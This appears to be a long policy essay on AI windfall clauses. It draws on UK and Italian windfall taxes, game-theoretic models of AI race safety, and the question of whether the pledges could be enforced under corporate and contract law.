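Investors worry that a windfall tax, once introduced, will not end, and the Energy Profits Levy shows why. The levy's terms in this table come from the North Sea regulator (the NSTA), the BBC's *What is the windfall tax on oil and gas companies* and a Treasury answer to MPs in Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025).

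| Announcement | Rate | End date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | December 2025 |
| November 2022 | 35%, from January 2023 | March 2028 |
| Spring 2024 | 35% | March 2029 |
| Autumn 2024 | 38%, from November 2024 | March 2030 |

Both main parties did this. Full Fact's *The Conservatives* (2026) corrected a claim by the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, that Labour had extended the levy to 2028 and 2029. A Conservative government had extended it to 2028 and announced the extension to 2029. Labour then added another year, raised the rate and abolished the general investment allowance.

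The Conservatives had tried to reassure investors. Sunak said at the start that he would phase the levy out if oil and gas prices returned to normal, but did not say what price was normal. The Treasury later promised to end it early if prices stayed at "historically normal levels for a sustained period", according to Tax Journal's *New energy profits levy mechanism to support investment*. However, the government acknowledged that it did not expect this to happen much before the levy was due to end. The guarantee was easy to give because ministers thought they would probably never have to honour it, and a windfall clause is easy to sign for the same reason.

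The levy will end in 2030 at the latest and has raised more than £11 billion, according to a Treasury answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Offshore Industry*. Its planned successor is closer to a windfall clause. Companies would automatically pay more tax in future price shocks, under rules set by the government beforehand, according to S&P Global's *UK plans to revamp North Sea windfall tax* (2025). Investors would therefore know the formula, though a later Parliament could change it.

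Every change to the rate and end date of the North Sea levy since 2022 has increased what the government could collect, as we would expect when ministers could propose changes and had a use for the money. Investors there worry that the levy will never end. Under a windfall clause, the company would have the most to gain from new terms, so we should expect pressure to reduce the payments, and the public would have to worry that the company will never start paying.

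The two worries need different remedies. A government can make its promise more believable by limiting its own freedom to tax, but a company that limits its own freedom to withhold payment still needs an outsider to enforce that limit. Investors can also see what a government does at every budget and adjust their plans, as they presumably have in the North Sea, whereas the public might discover that a company's promise was worthless only after the company had become too rich to challenge.

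### Italy's tax with an exit

Italy's windfall tax on banks is a useful test of what companies do when they have an alternative to paying. In August 2023 the government announced, without warning, a 40% tax on the extra interest income that banks were earning as rates rose. According to ANSA's *Bank stocks recover on windfall-tax clarification* (2023), Italian banks lost nearly €9 billion of market value in a day. They regained about €4 billion the next day, after the economy ministry said it would cap the tax at 0.1% of each bank's assets.

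EY's *Italian Parliament passes Italian Windfall Tax for banks* (2023) describes the version that became law in October. It taxed the part of a bank's 2023 interest margin that was more than 10% above the 2021 figure, with a new cap of 0.26% of risk-weighted assets. Apparently in response to the European Central Bank (ECB), Parliament also let banks avoid the tax by putting at least two and a half times the amount due into a reserve that they could not distribute to shareholders. A bank kept this money and could count it towards its required capital. If it ever distributed the reserve, it would owe the tax within 30 days, with interest.

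Fonte and Za, reporting for Reuters, quoted people close to the matter who thought Italian banks would find it hard to justify paying the tax when they could keep the cash. Reuters' *Italian banks add 4.5 billion euros in capital due to one-off tax* (2023) listed ten banks that faced an estimated €1.80 billion of tax and were putting €4.53 billion into reserves instead. The following year, the economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, said the government had no record of any payments, according to Reuters' *Italy has so far raised no money from bank windfall tax*.

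The government later recovered some of the money by changing the law. EY's *Italian Parliament approves 2026 Budget Law with tax measures affecting banks* (2026) explains that from 2029 the authorities will presume that any profits a bank distributes come from its reserve, which would make the original tax due. A bank could avoid this by paying 27.5% of the reserve it held at the end of 2025, or 33% if it waited another year. The reserve was two and a half times the tax, so a bank that paid the 27.5% rate paid about 69% of its original bill, roughly two years late.

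Il Sole 24 Ore's *Banks use the 'discount' of the Manoeuvre* puts the payments at just over €1.8 billion, on reserves of €6.8 billion, and the banks' saving at about €800 million. This total is different from the €1.8 billion that Reuters reported in 2023, which was the full bill for only ten banks. Il Sole 24 Ore's total may be too high, because the payments it gives for eight individual banks, some of them estimates, add up to about €1.2 billion. To reach €1.8 billion, nearly every other bank with a reserve would have had to pay, presumably including cooperative banks, which the law largely spared from the 2029 rule.

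The Italian banks' choice shows how directors treat a cheaper option that the law allows, but not how companies treat promises, because the banks had never promised to share their profits. If a windfall clause let a signatory postpone payment while it built data centres, or put the money into a fund it controlled, its directors would have the same reason to choose that option as the banks had. They would probably tell shareholders that they had no choice. Italy could pass another law to make the banks' option less attractive, but a distributor would need the signatory's consent to change the clause.

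The banks could not rely on the government either. In October 2026, when Giorgetti was planning to ask them for more money, reporters asked him about the industry's complaint that he was changing the rules after a deal the year before. He replied that the rules had not changed but the circumstances had, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Manovra*. A company that wanted to renegotiate a windfall clause could also say that circumstances had changed, and that might well be true.

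### If a government taxes the windfall anyway

Italy and the UK have repeatedly sought more tax revenue from profitable industries in 2026, mostly by raising existing taxes. *Banche e manovra, il prelievo da 4,4 miliardi* (Petroni, 2026) puts the levy on banks in Italy's 2027 budget at €4.4 billion. The ECB had warned Italy in December 2025 that repeated one-off taxes damage investors' confidence (Bloomberg Government, *Italy Warned by ECB That One-Off Taxes Hurt Investor Confidence*, 2025). It repeated the warning almost word for word a year later, according to Europa Press' *El BCE advierte a Italia sobre su intención de subir los impuestos* (2026). Italy was then ready to reconsider the increases, according to 24 Orë's *Italia gati të rishikojë rritjen e taksave për bankat* (2026). In the UK, the Chancellor doubled a surcharge on bank profits to 6% (Financial News, *Healey extends electricity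 VAT cut and doubles bank surcharge to 6%*, 2026), though the surcharge is not strictly a windfall tax.

O'Keefe and colleagues say that a private contract cannot override a tax, so a company that signs a windfall clause cannot assume it will avoid a windfall tax. They leave open whether companies could deduct their payments under the clause when calculating such a tax, and suggest that a suitable tax might replace all or part of the clause.

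These choices would greatly affect who receives the money. Suppose the company with a $5 trillion profit in 2060 also faces a 20% tax on its profit above 1% of GWP. The table shows how much each party would receive that year, in billions of dollars, excluding ordinary corporation tax.

| Arrangement | Distributor | Government | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays both in full | 488 | 464 | 952 |
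| It deducts its clause payment before calculating the tax | 488 | 366 | 854 |
| It subtracts the tax from its clause payment | 24 | 464 | 488 |
| The tax replaces the clause | 0 | 464 | 464 |

Letting a tax replace the pledged payment protects the company from paying twice, but it sends almost all the money to one government instead of the distributor. The independent body that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would have to decide whether the tax was well-designed and broadly legitimate enough to justify that.

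The PPL litigation suggests how hard that decision could be. American courts spent years deciding whether one British tax was similar enough to an income tax to qualify for a credit, even though they had a statute, detailed regulations and an exact formula. "Well-designed" and "broadly legitimate" are much vaguer tests, and far more money would depend on them.

Letting a tax replace the clause could also give a company and its home government a common interest in a weak tax, at the expense of people in other countries. If a 5% tax on profit above 1% of GWP were enough to replace the clause, the company in the example would pay $116 billion instead of $488 billion, and its government would collect $116 billion instead of nothing. Subtracting the tax from the clause payment instead would keep the company's total payment at $488 billion, which would remove its reason to seek a weak tax, though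 the government would still gain from one.

A pledge might also prevent a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments may be less likely to tax a signatory excessively, because people who expect to benefit from the clause would object. They present this as a reason for companies to sign, but it is a risk for the public, since a government might give up an enforceable tax in return for a promise that the company later weakens. The government could change its mind, as Italy's did, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect a tax to be much harder to pass once a company has windfall profits to spend on lobbying against it.

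The threat of a tax can make companies more willing to sign a contract. In April 2026 the UK government announced it would raise its levy on electricity generators' exceptional receipts from 45% to 55% and extend it beyond 2028. According to *What is the windfall tax on oil and gas companies?*, a later version of the BBC's explainer, ministers hoped the threat would encourage generators to switch to fixed-price contracts.

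A government could similarly tax AI companies' extreme profits unless they had signed an adequate windfall clause. Rivals within its jurisdiction would then bear a similar burden whether or not they signed. However, the clause would have to cost companies about as much as the tax, or they would choose the cheaper option, as the Italian banks did.

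## Would competition push companies to sign, leave or refuse to pay?

A company might sign a windfall clause even without the threat of a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues expect signing to win goodwill from customers, attract employees and make hostile political action less likely. In one study they cite, companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than those with a poor one. Even a fraction of that saving would matter to a developer bidding for scarce AI researchers. But the figure compares different companies, and a promise that may never cost anything might not earn that kind of reputation.

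Timing also favours signing. The goodwill begins on the day a company signs, but the large payments come decades later, if at all. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company could therefore come out ahead even if the total benefits and costs were equal. The company would also have received much of what it signed for before the large payments came due.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a government would hesitate to seize a company that had promised to share its profits with the whole world, because other countries would object. A 2026 bill from Senator Sanders's office gives some reason to doubt this. Its text lists OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" and Anthropic's for a sovereign wealth fund before setting out an excise tax on large AI companies. These were proposals, not signed promises, but a company that talks about sharing its wealth may give lawmakers an argument for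 taking it.

### Would investors go elsewhere?

An investor choosing between two similar developers would pay less for the one that had pledged part of its profits. How much less depends on the size of the pledge. The $488 billion owed on a $5 trillion profit is 9.8% of that profit. Suppose a developer would be worth $1 trillion without a clause, with half of that value coming from the chance of such a windfall. The clause lowers its value by $49 billion. To raise $50 billion, it must sell about 5.3% of itself instead of 5%, which is a drawback but gives investors little reason to leave. If it had pledged its entire windfall, it would have to sell 10%.

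If the company pays the distributor in ordinary shares, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, it can protect later investors by selling them preferred shares. The cost then falls on founders, employees and early investors, who probably have the most say over whether to sign.

Anthropic has come closest to testing this. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that it planned to commit 5% of its shares while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when it most needed to attract investors. Anthropic said the stake could increase as it grew. Its managers evidently thought investors would tolerate a pledge of that size. A fixed 5% is also easy to price, unlike a formula that depends on the size of the world economy in 2060.

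### A race in which caution costs time

Companies might also sign because a clause would make their competition less dangerous. This argument rests on a model that Bostrom, who first proposed the clause, built with two colleagues. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe the race:

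- Capability (c) is how quickly a company could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each company's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety (s) is the chance that a company's AI will not cause a disaster. Each company chooses its own level, from 0 to 1.
- Enmity (e) is how bad a rival's victory would be, compared with a disaster. At 0 a company doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

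Precautions slow a company down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The expected payoffs are therefore:

winner's payoff = s

loser's payoff = (1 − e) × the winner's safety

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of its closest rival. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2. Winning this way is worth about s − 0.2 to the rival, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is enmity. The rival therefore prefers to overtake whenever s is greater than 0.2/e, so the leader must keep its safety down to that level to stay ahead. In general, the limit is the size of the lead divided by e. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 limits safety to 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that enmity, a leader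 that is at least 0.5 ahead can be completely safe and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. For two companies with a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither company knows even its own capability. The risk is about 19% if each knows only its own, and 23% if each also knows the other's.

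### Adding a pledge

Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack added a windfall clause to this model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. The winner gives away a pledged share of the prize, t. Donation enmity, d, measures how a company feels about where the money goes. At 0, a donation is as good as keeping the prize, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The payoffs become:

winner's payoff = (1 − td) × s

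loser's payoff = (1 − td − e(1 − t)) × the winner's safety

A larger pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. If companies pledge everything (t = 1), winner and loser each get the winner's safety multiplied by (1 − d). No company can then gain by reducing safety, so every company chooses full safety and expects a payoff of 1 − d.

To see whether companies would agree to this, take the two-company race again, with capabilities public by the time the companies choose their safety.

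1. Without a clause, the average chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − e/2 + e²/12, which is 0.771 when enmity is 0.5. (The general formula is longer, but it reduces to this for two companies and a maximum capability of 2.)
2. Each company is equally likely to win or lose. Its expected payoff is (0.5 × 0.771) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.771), or about 0.58.
3. With a full pledge its payoff is 1 − d. This is higher than 0.58 if donation enmity is below about 0.42.

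A company would therefore promise its whole windfall if it valued a prize given to good causes at more than about 58% of a prize it could keep.

Bova and colleagues found that companies are more willing to accept a full pledge as the race becomes more dangerous, because they have less to lose and more safety to gain. Applying their formulas to four races shows how large this effect is.

| Companies | Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk of disaster without a clause | Highest donation enmity at which companies accept a full pledge |
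|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% | 0.71 |

With five companies, or with two that are close in capability, a company would accept a full pledge even if it disliked the donations somewhat more than a rival winning.

The result depends heavily on companies caring what happens to the money. A company interested only in its own profits values a rival's victory, a donation and a disaster all at zero, so e and d are both 1. The clause then shrinks the prize without changing how the company weighs speed against safety, and the company only loses by signing. Directors with a duty to their shareholders may be closer to this case than to one in which a donated dollar is worth 70 cents.

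A full pledge is also far larger than the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. With donation enmity of 0.3, a 9.8% pledge lowers the risk in the two-company race from 23% to about 21%, and a 50% pledge lowers it to 14%. Their clause might distribute a lot of money, but this model gives little reason to expect it to make AI much safer.

### Leaders who want to leave

A company might sign before a clear leader emerges and regret it once it is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that this would be rare. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would rather keep the clause, because its payoff is 0.7 under a full pledge with donation enmity of 0.3 and 0.4 without a clause.

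The leader would like a weaker clause even more. A pledge of about 68% would be enough to make this particular race completely safe, and would raise the leader's payoff to 0.8. The leader would therefore ask to renegotiate, and could truthfully say that the change would not make anyone less safe. Bova and colleagues accept that a winner would want to weaken a strong early clause. In their model this can be done safely, but the good causes would lose nearly a third of the money.

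A leader that is far ahead gains nothing from the clause. If its lead is 0.5 or more, it is already sure to win and avoid disaster, so its payoff is 1 without a clause and 0.7 with a full pledge. In the two-company race, the lead is that large 56% of the time. Leaders with slightly smaller leads would also rather leave, bringing the total share that would to 68%.

Bova and colleagues base their conclusion on averages over many possible leads, which hide how often a leader would be better off without the clause. Their claim holds up better in dangerous races. The share of such leaders falls to 38% with five companies, and to 9% with two companies and a maximum capability of only 0.5. Companies are therefore most likely to stay in a clause when the race is close. A company that has pulled far ahead is the most likely to earn the windfall and has the most reason to leave.

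### What the model takes for granted

In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to give up profits while its rivals keep theirs. Bova and colleagues borrow this condition from assurance contracts, in which people promise to contribute only if enough others do. However, it also lets any one company block the clause by refusing to sign. OpenAI's idea of giving the public a 5% stake had a similar design. According to Tom's Hardware, all the leading developers were to contribute, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

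Bova and colleagues also assume that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, but Nvidia's profits give reason to doubt this. A chipmaker could earn profits above 1% of gross world product by selling equipment to the companies that are racing, without developing dangerous AI that it would need to slow down. It would then have no safety reason to sign. If the rule also required the chipmaker's signature, it could block a clause that the AI developers wanted.

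Their remaining assumption is that the winner pays. They mention that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and reply that companies gain so much from a safer race that they have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves. That incentive exists while the race is still going on.

### After the race is won

Once a company has built the AI and avoided disaster, paying cannot make the race any safer. The clause did its work earlier, by changing what each company expected to keep. The winner now has the profit, and the benefit it got from its rivals' caution is in the past. If it cares only about money, its decision comes down to one comparison:

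pay if the expected cost of breaking the promise is greater than the amount owed

The company in the 2060 example would owe $488 billion in a single year. If it refused to pay, a court might make it pay anyway, and it could also lose customers and staff and face retaliation from governments. If the company thinks the distributor has a 90% chance of collecting the full amount in court, refusing saves it an average of $48.8 billion a year, so it would refuse unless it expected the other losses to exceed that. If the distributor's chance is only 50%, the other losses would have to exceed $244 billion a year for the company to pay.

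A company that likes the distributor's causes is easier to hold to its promise. If its donation enmity is 0.3, it counts each dollar it pays as a loss of 30 cents. It would then pay the $488 billion if refusing would cost it more than about $146 billion, even if no court could force it to pay.

Doubts about payment also affect the race itself, because rivals anticipate whether the winner will pay. If everyone thinks there is a 50% chance that the winner will pay, a full pledge affects their choices as much as a pledge of half that is sure to be paid. In the two-company race, the risk of disaster is then 14% instead of zero. If nobody expects the winner to pay, the risk returns to 23%, even though every company has signed.

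The winner might still have a strategic reason to pay if it expects to compete again over a more powerful system, because it may want its rivals to trust the next clause. This reason disappears if the first victory is decisive, which is also when the profits are likely to be largest.

Handing over shares in advance would make refusal harder. The distributor would already own part of the company, so managers could deny it money only by withholding dividends from every shareholder or diluting its stake. Anthropic's planned fund lacks this protection. According to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Anthropic is setting it up as a wholly owned company. If it were a non-profit foundation instead, it would have to give away at least a set fraction of its money every year and make its tax returns public.

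### Who would control the money?

A windfall clause could make winning the AI race more attractive to managers if they control the donations, as Larks (2023), a contributor to the EA Forum, argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. A chief executive normally decides how to spend only a small part of a company's profit, because the rest belongs to shareholders. One commenter gave the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of the company and so receives 10% of the profit without a clause. If the company had to give away half its profit, the chief executive would receive 5% but could direct the donated 50% to causes of their choice. Someone with strong political views might well prefer that.

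The clause would also leave executives at the losing companies worse off. They probably own some of the winning company through their savings, and it would reduce the value of those shares while giving a competitor an enormous charitable budget. Larks notes that many technology executives are politically active and disagree with one another.

The objection fits into the model of Bova and colleagues, who give winners and losers the same donation enmity. Suppose instead that it is 0.1 for a winner who picks the causes and 0.7 for a loser who dislikes them. In the two-company race with a full pledge, the risk of disaster then rises from 23% to about 30%. In general, if w is the winner's donation enmity and l is the loser's, a clause makes the race more dangerous whenever:

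l − w > e × (1 − w)

In the comments, one reader replied to Larks that in O'Keefe and colleagues' sketches, the money goes to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks answered that no company seemed to have set up such a trust, and that managers would have a lot of influence over its membership if one did. Another reader asked whether board supervision would help. Larks thought it would stop gross abuses but not much else, since founders often fill their boards with friends or hold shares with extra votes. The first reader also suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would improve the chief executive's incentives, but thought that shareholders who already gave to charity might treat it as if there were no clause.

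Larks proposes naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. The winner and the loser would then feel much the same about the donations, as the model requires. The objection is therefore strong against a fund that the winner runs, such as Anthropic's, but weak against a clause with an independent distributor. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that Anthropic's fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving. As long as Anthropic keeps to that policy, it rules out some of the uses that worried Larks.

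### Newer models of the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states that each decide when to deploy a powerful AI. V is the value of the AI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is the harm a disaster does to each side, and I is the cost of investment. The side that deploys second receives a share S of the prize.

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

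follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The cost of disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. However large that cost is, it gives neither side a reason to wait, and each wants to deploy first as soon as V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π). In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a company overtakes its rival by making its own AI less safe, so the danger gives it some reason to hold back.

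Tan proposes a windfall clause as a remedy and calculates how much the follower must receive for the two sides to wait as long as would be best for them jointly:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

If the AI has an 80% chance of being safe and a disaster would cost each side ten times the investment, the follower must receive 40% of the prize. This share gets closer to one half as the danger increases.

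But an ordinary windfall clause pays the public, not the follower. If the follower receives nothing, a 9.8% pledge raises the value at which the leader deploys by only about 11%. In this example it needs to rise fivefold, which would require the leader to give away 80% of the prize. Sharing with the follower works better because it makes losing less bad as well as making winning less valuable.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the size of the prize for commercial leadership, though it does not study windfall clauses. In its model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Gan assumes, for illustration, a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. The risk drops to 48.7% when the prize falls from half of the industry's final value to a quarter, but in Gan's formula this large improvement requires removing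 two-thirds of the prize. A company in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated hazard by at least 8.3%. Taking 9.8% off the prize would lower that threshold only to about 7.9%.

Gan also finds that a voluntary promise to go slower "would not hold", because each company would gain by speeding up again. If one company slows down alone, it achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a rule binding all three would bring. A windfall clause has an advantage over such a promise only if the company expects to pay, because it then has less to gain from speed.

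Companies might also slow down without any pledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies in which the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. It can pause because the rival also wants to avoid a disaster. If real companies behave like this, a clause offers them less extra safety, so they have less reason to sign one.

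Another proposal does not require every competitor to agree. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's payoffs to any number of racers and lets pairs of them make deals to share their work, with each partner checking the other's compliance. If one partner cheated, the other could start racing again with its own AI programme, whereas the distributor under a windfall clause would have only its contract to rely on.

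## Could anyone make a company pay?

Shareholders might sue to stop a signatory from paying under a windfall clause, and the distributor might sue to make it pay. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote mostly about the shareholders, and their argument that such a suit would fail is fairly strong. The distributor would have a good case against a company that had reported its profits but not paid, and a much weaker one against a company that had got rid of its best AI before the profits arrived.

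### May the directors sign?

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law matters most here. Delaware lets companies give to charity, but directors must use that power in the company's interests. Under the business judgment rule, judges rarely second-guess a decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith. The benefit to the company can be as vague as goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case of an American court striking down a company's charitable gift. A manager who drew a salary from the charity would probably lose the rule's protection, but courts don't seem to mind managers favouring a pet cause.

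Delaware courts also require a gift to be "reasonable". They use the federal limit on tax deductions for charity, which is 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, one side valued a company's gift to a museum at 7% of its net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right.

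A windfall payment could exceed 10% of a year's profit, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should consider the clause's expected cost on the day it was signed. They compare it to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that ended up worth over $5.3 billion. The company had been valued at only $100 million earlier that year, so the grant looks absurd in hindsight but was probably reasonable when the board made it.

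The comparison is less helpful once directors can foresee the windfall. A board that grants an option a week before announcing a breakthrough knows the option is worth far more than it appears. Directors who signed a windfall clause in 2026 at an expected cost of about $78 billion, as in the earlier example, couldn't defend it by saying it would cost the company little.

They might have a better defence in the percentages. Under the illustrative windfall function, payments stay below 10% of pre-tax profit until the profit reaches about 1.9% of GWP, and below 17% until it reaches about 6.4%. A higher chance of a windfall raises the expected payment and the expected profit together, so the share of profit that the company gives away doesn't change. (The guide is less useful for a developer with no taxable income, since 10% of nothing is nothing.)

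The directors would have more trouble showing a benefit to the company, because they would need to believe that goodwill, easier recruitment and friendlier politics were worth about $78 billion. A judge would probably still defer to a board that had taken advice and recorded its reasons. Anthropic's board may have more discretion because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. But even O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing might breach directors' duties if windfall profits were "imminent".

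### Does signing create a debt?

American courts generally enforce a promise when each side gives the other something, but are more reluctant to enforce a promised gift. The exchange doesn't have to be equal in value. In *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, part of a series of EA Forum posts on the clause, law student John Bridge suggests that the distributor could pay the company $1 or publicise its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the distributor promise to publicise the company's giving and set up the charitable programmes.

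If the clause involved no exchange, the distributor could still invoke promissory estoppel, under which courts enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a pledge to a charity is binding even without proof that the charity relied on it. California and New York still require that the charity or someone else acted because of the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor, or persuading other companies to sign, would be enough.

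This doctrine is risky to depend on, because a judge can limit the award to what the charity spent in reliance on the promise. A charity that had spent $50 million on staff and offices might then recover only $50 million of a $488 billion debt. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts often enforce the whole promise, and cite a 1902 California case in which the court awarded the full $2,000 although the other side had spent only about $1,500. But the gap in that case was only about $500. A real exchange of promises would be much safer and cost almost nothing to arrange.

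### Shareholders who object later

Suppose the directors sign the clause lawfully, and decades later a shareholder asks a Delaware court to block a payment of $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the law might, oddly, allow directors to make the promise but forbid them to keep it. They expect judges to reject this reading, since directors have to make many decisions that are sensible at the time and turn out badly.

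The shareholder would probably also be too late. Delaware courts generally allow three years from the decision to challenge a breach of directors' duties. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract the company had made in 1986, and argued that each payment under it was a new wrong. The court disagreed because the company was legally obliged to make the payments while the contract stood.

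A clause signed in 2026 would therefore be fairly safe from shareholders after 2029. This favours companies that sign early, when few shareholders think the clause will ever matter. If a company signed just before a windfall, the cost would be obvious to shareholders throughout those three years. Renegotiation would presumably start a new three-year period for the new terms.

Even a timely suit might fail, because judges weigh the harm an injunction would do to others before issuing one. In a 2012 case about Kinder Morgan's takeover of the energy company El Paso, a Delaware judge thought the shareholders would probably prove their complaint, but refused to rewrite the agreement at Kinder Morgan's expense. A court could protect an innocent distributor in the same way. In the earlier *Revlon* takeover case, however, the court overrode the contractual rights of a bidder that had worked with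 the board to shut out a rival. A court might treat a distributor controlled by the company's own managers more like that bidder.

### What could the distributor recover?

Bridge's *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* considers a company that breaks the contract before it earns a windfall. It applies English law, but the rules are broadly similar in other countries whose law descends from it. Courts usually award damages, which should leave the injured party as well off as if the other side had kept its promise. But they ignore losses that are no more than "remote speculation", and a company could argue that profits above 1% of gross world product are too speculative to count.

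Bridge gives the example of a major shareholder who believes one of the company's business units has an 80% chance of triggering the clause soon, though few others agree. The company sells the unit to a buyer that never signed, takes shares in the buyer as payment, and passes them on to its own shareholders. Those shareholders still own part of the AI, but the clause no longer covers it. The distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth and that the company had knowingly or carelessly broken its obligations. To undo the sale, it would also have to prove the buyer had acted in bad faith.

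The company and a judge could disagree by trillions of dollars about what the distributor's claim is worth. In the 2060 example, the payments are worth about $4.88 trillion when they begin. At an 80% chance of payment, the claim just before then is worth about $3.9 trillion. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $49 billion, and one who thought the payments were remote speculation would award nothing.

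A court can also order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English judges seldom do this if they think damages are adequate, and they won't do it if the company would have to break a contract with an innocent third party. Bridge recommends several changes to the clause:

- A panel of experts, chosen in advance, would decide how likely the windfall was.
- Both sides would agree in the contract that a windfall was not remote speculation, so that the company couldn't later claim that it was.
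- The company would promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, because judges are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that money can't replace.

Bridge doubts that these would be enough. The company would want sceptics on the panel. A judge might treat the agreed statement as a penalty, and English courts will not enforce a term that is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest. Bridge concludes that a rational developer would usually prefer to break the contract, and that people working on AI policy should have much less confidence in the clause.

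This goes too far for a company that has already earned the money. Bridge accepts that remoteness would not be a problem for overdue payments, and that a judge would hardly doubt profits the company had already made. But it sets aside the simplest remedy, a debt claim, because it considers payments under the clause always too speculative. Once the company has published its accounts, the windfall function gives an exact figure, and a creditor suing for a fixed sum doesn't have to prove how much it has lost.

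The objection is much stronger against an early exit. English courts can disregard a sham company. They can also undo some transfers meant to cheat creditors, but only if the buyer paid significantly less than the asset was worth, which is hard to show when few people expect the windfall. American law implies a duty of good faith into contracts, though the distributor would still have to prove what the company knew. An injunction could stop a sale only if the distributor heard about it in time, and Bridge points out that a company can transfer intellectual property instantly. A clause requiring several months' notice of any large AI sale would at least give the distributor a chance to act.

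Bridge asked for an experienced barrister to check the argument, and shelved the project in 2023.

### Who could sue, and who could let the company off?

The distributor could sue the company because the distributor is a party to the contract. Members of the public generally couldn't, unless the contract gave them that right. If the distributor's managers neglected their job, usually only a state attorney general could sue them, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The researchers like the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's charter should give an outsider the right to monitor its managers and sue them.

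The distributor could also forgive part of the debt, sometimes for good reasons. If it had a 50% chance of winning $488 billion in court, it would gain on average by accepting any settlement above $244 billion. A company could therefore reduce its bill by making the distributor's case look doubtful. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest encouraging companies to sign by giving them some influence over how the distributor spends the money. If that influence extended to appointments, the company would help choose the people who decide whether to sue it. One safeguard would be to require the consent of Manne's outsider for any waiver or new terms.

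Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a donor could enforce a charitable promise. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a profit-making business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss the case as too late, because on Musk's version of events he had sued within the three-year limit, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

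On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury decided that Musk had missed the deadline to sue. Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) reported that his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust also failed. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

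The OpenAI case shows that a donor's claim can reach trial and then fail because of a time limit, without a ruling on whether the company broke its promise. The passage of time would protect a distributor against shareholders' claims, but it could also defeat a distributor that was slow to sue. A missed payment has a clear date, but the date on which a company abandoned its mission is open to dispute. A distributor would also find it harder to establish when a company that was gradually moving its research elsewhere had first broken the contract.

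### Mergers, moves and new charters

When two companies merge, the surviving company normally takes on the debts of both. But a signatory could instead become the subsidiary of a company that never signed. The clause would then apply only to the subsidiary's profits, and the new parent could develop its next AI in another part of the group. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a subsidiary's guarantee of its parent's debts is harder to enforce in court than a parent's guarantee of its subsidiary's. They suggest adapting protections from loan agreements, which often limit what a borrower may do with its business. A windfall clause could require any new parent to sign before the takeover went through.

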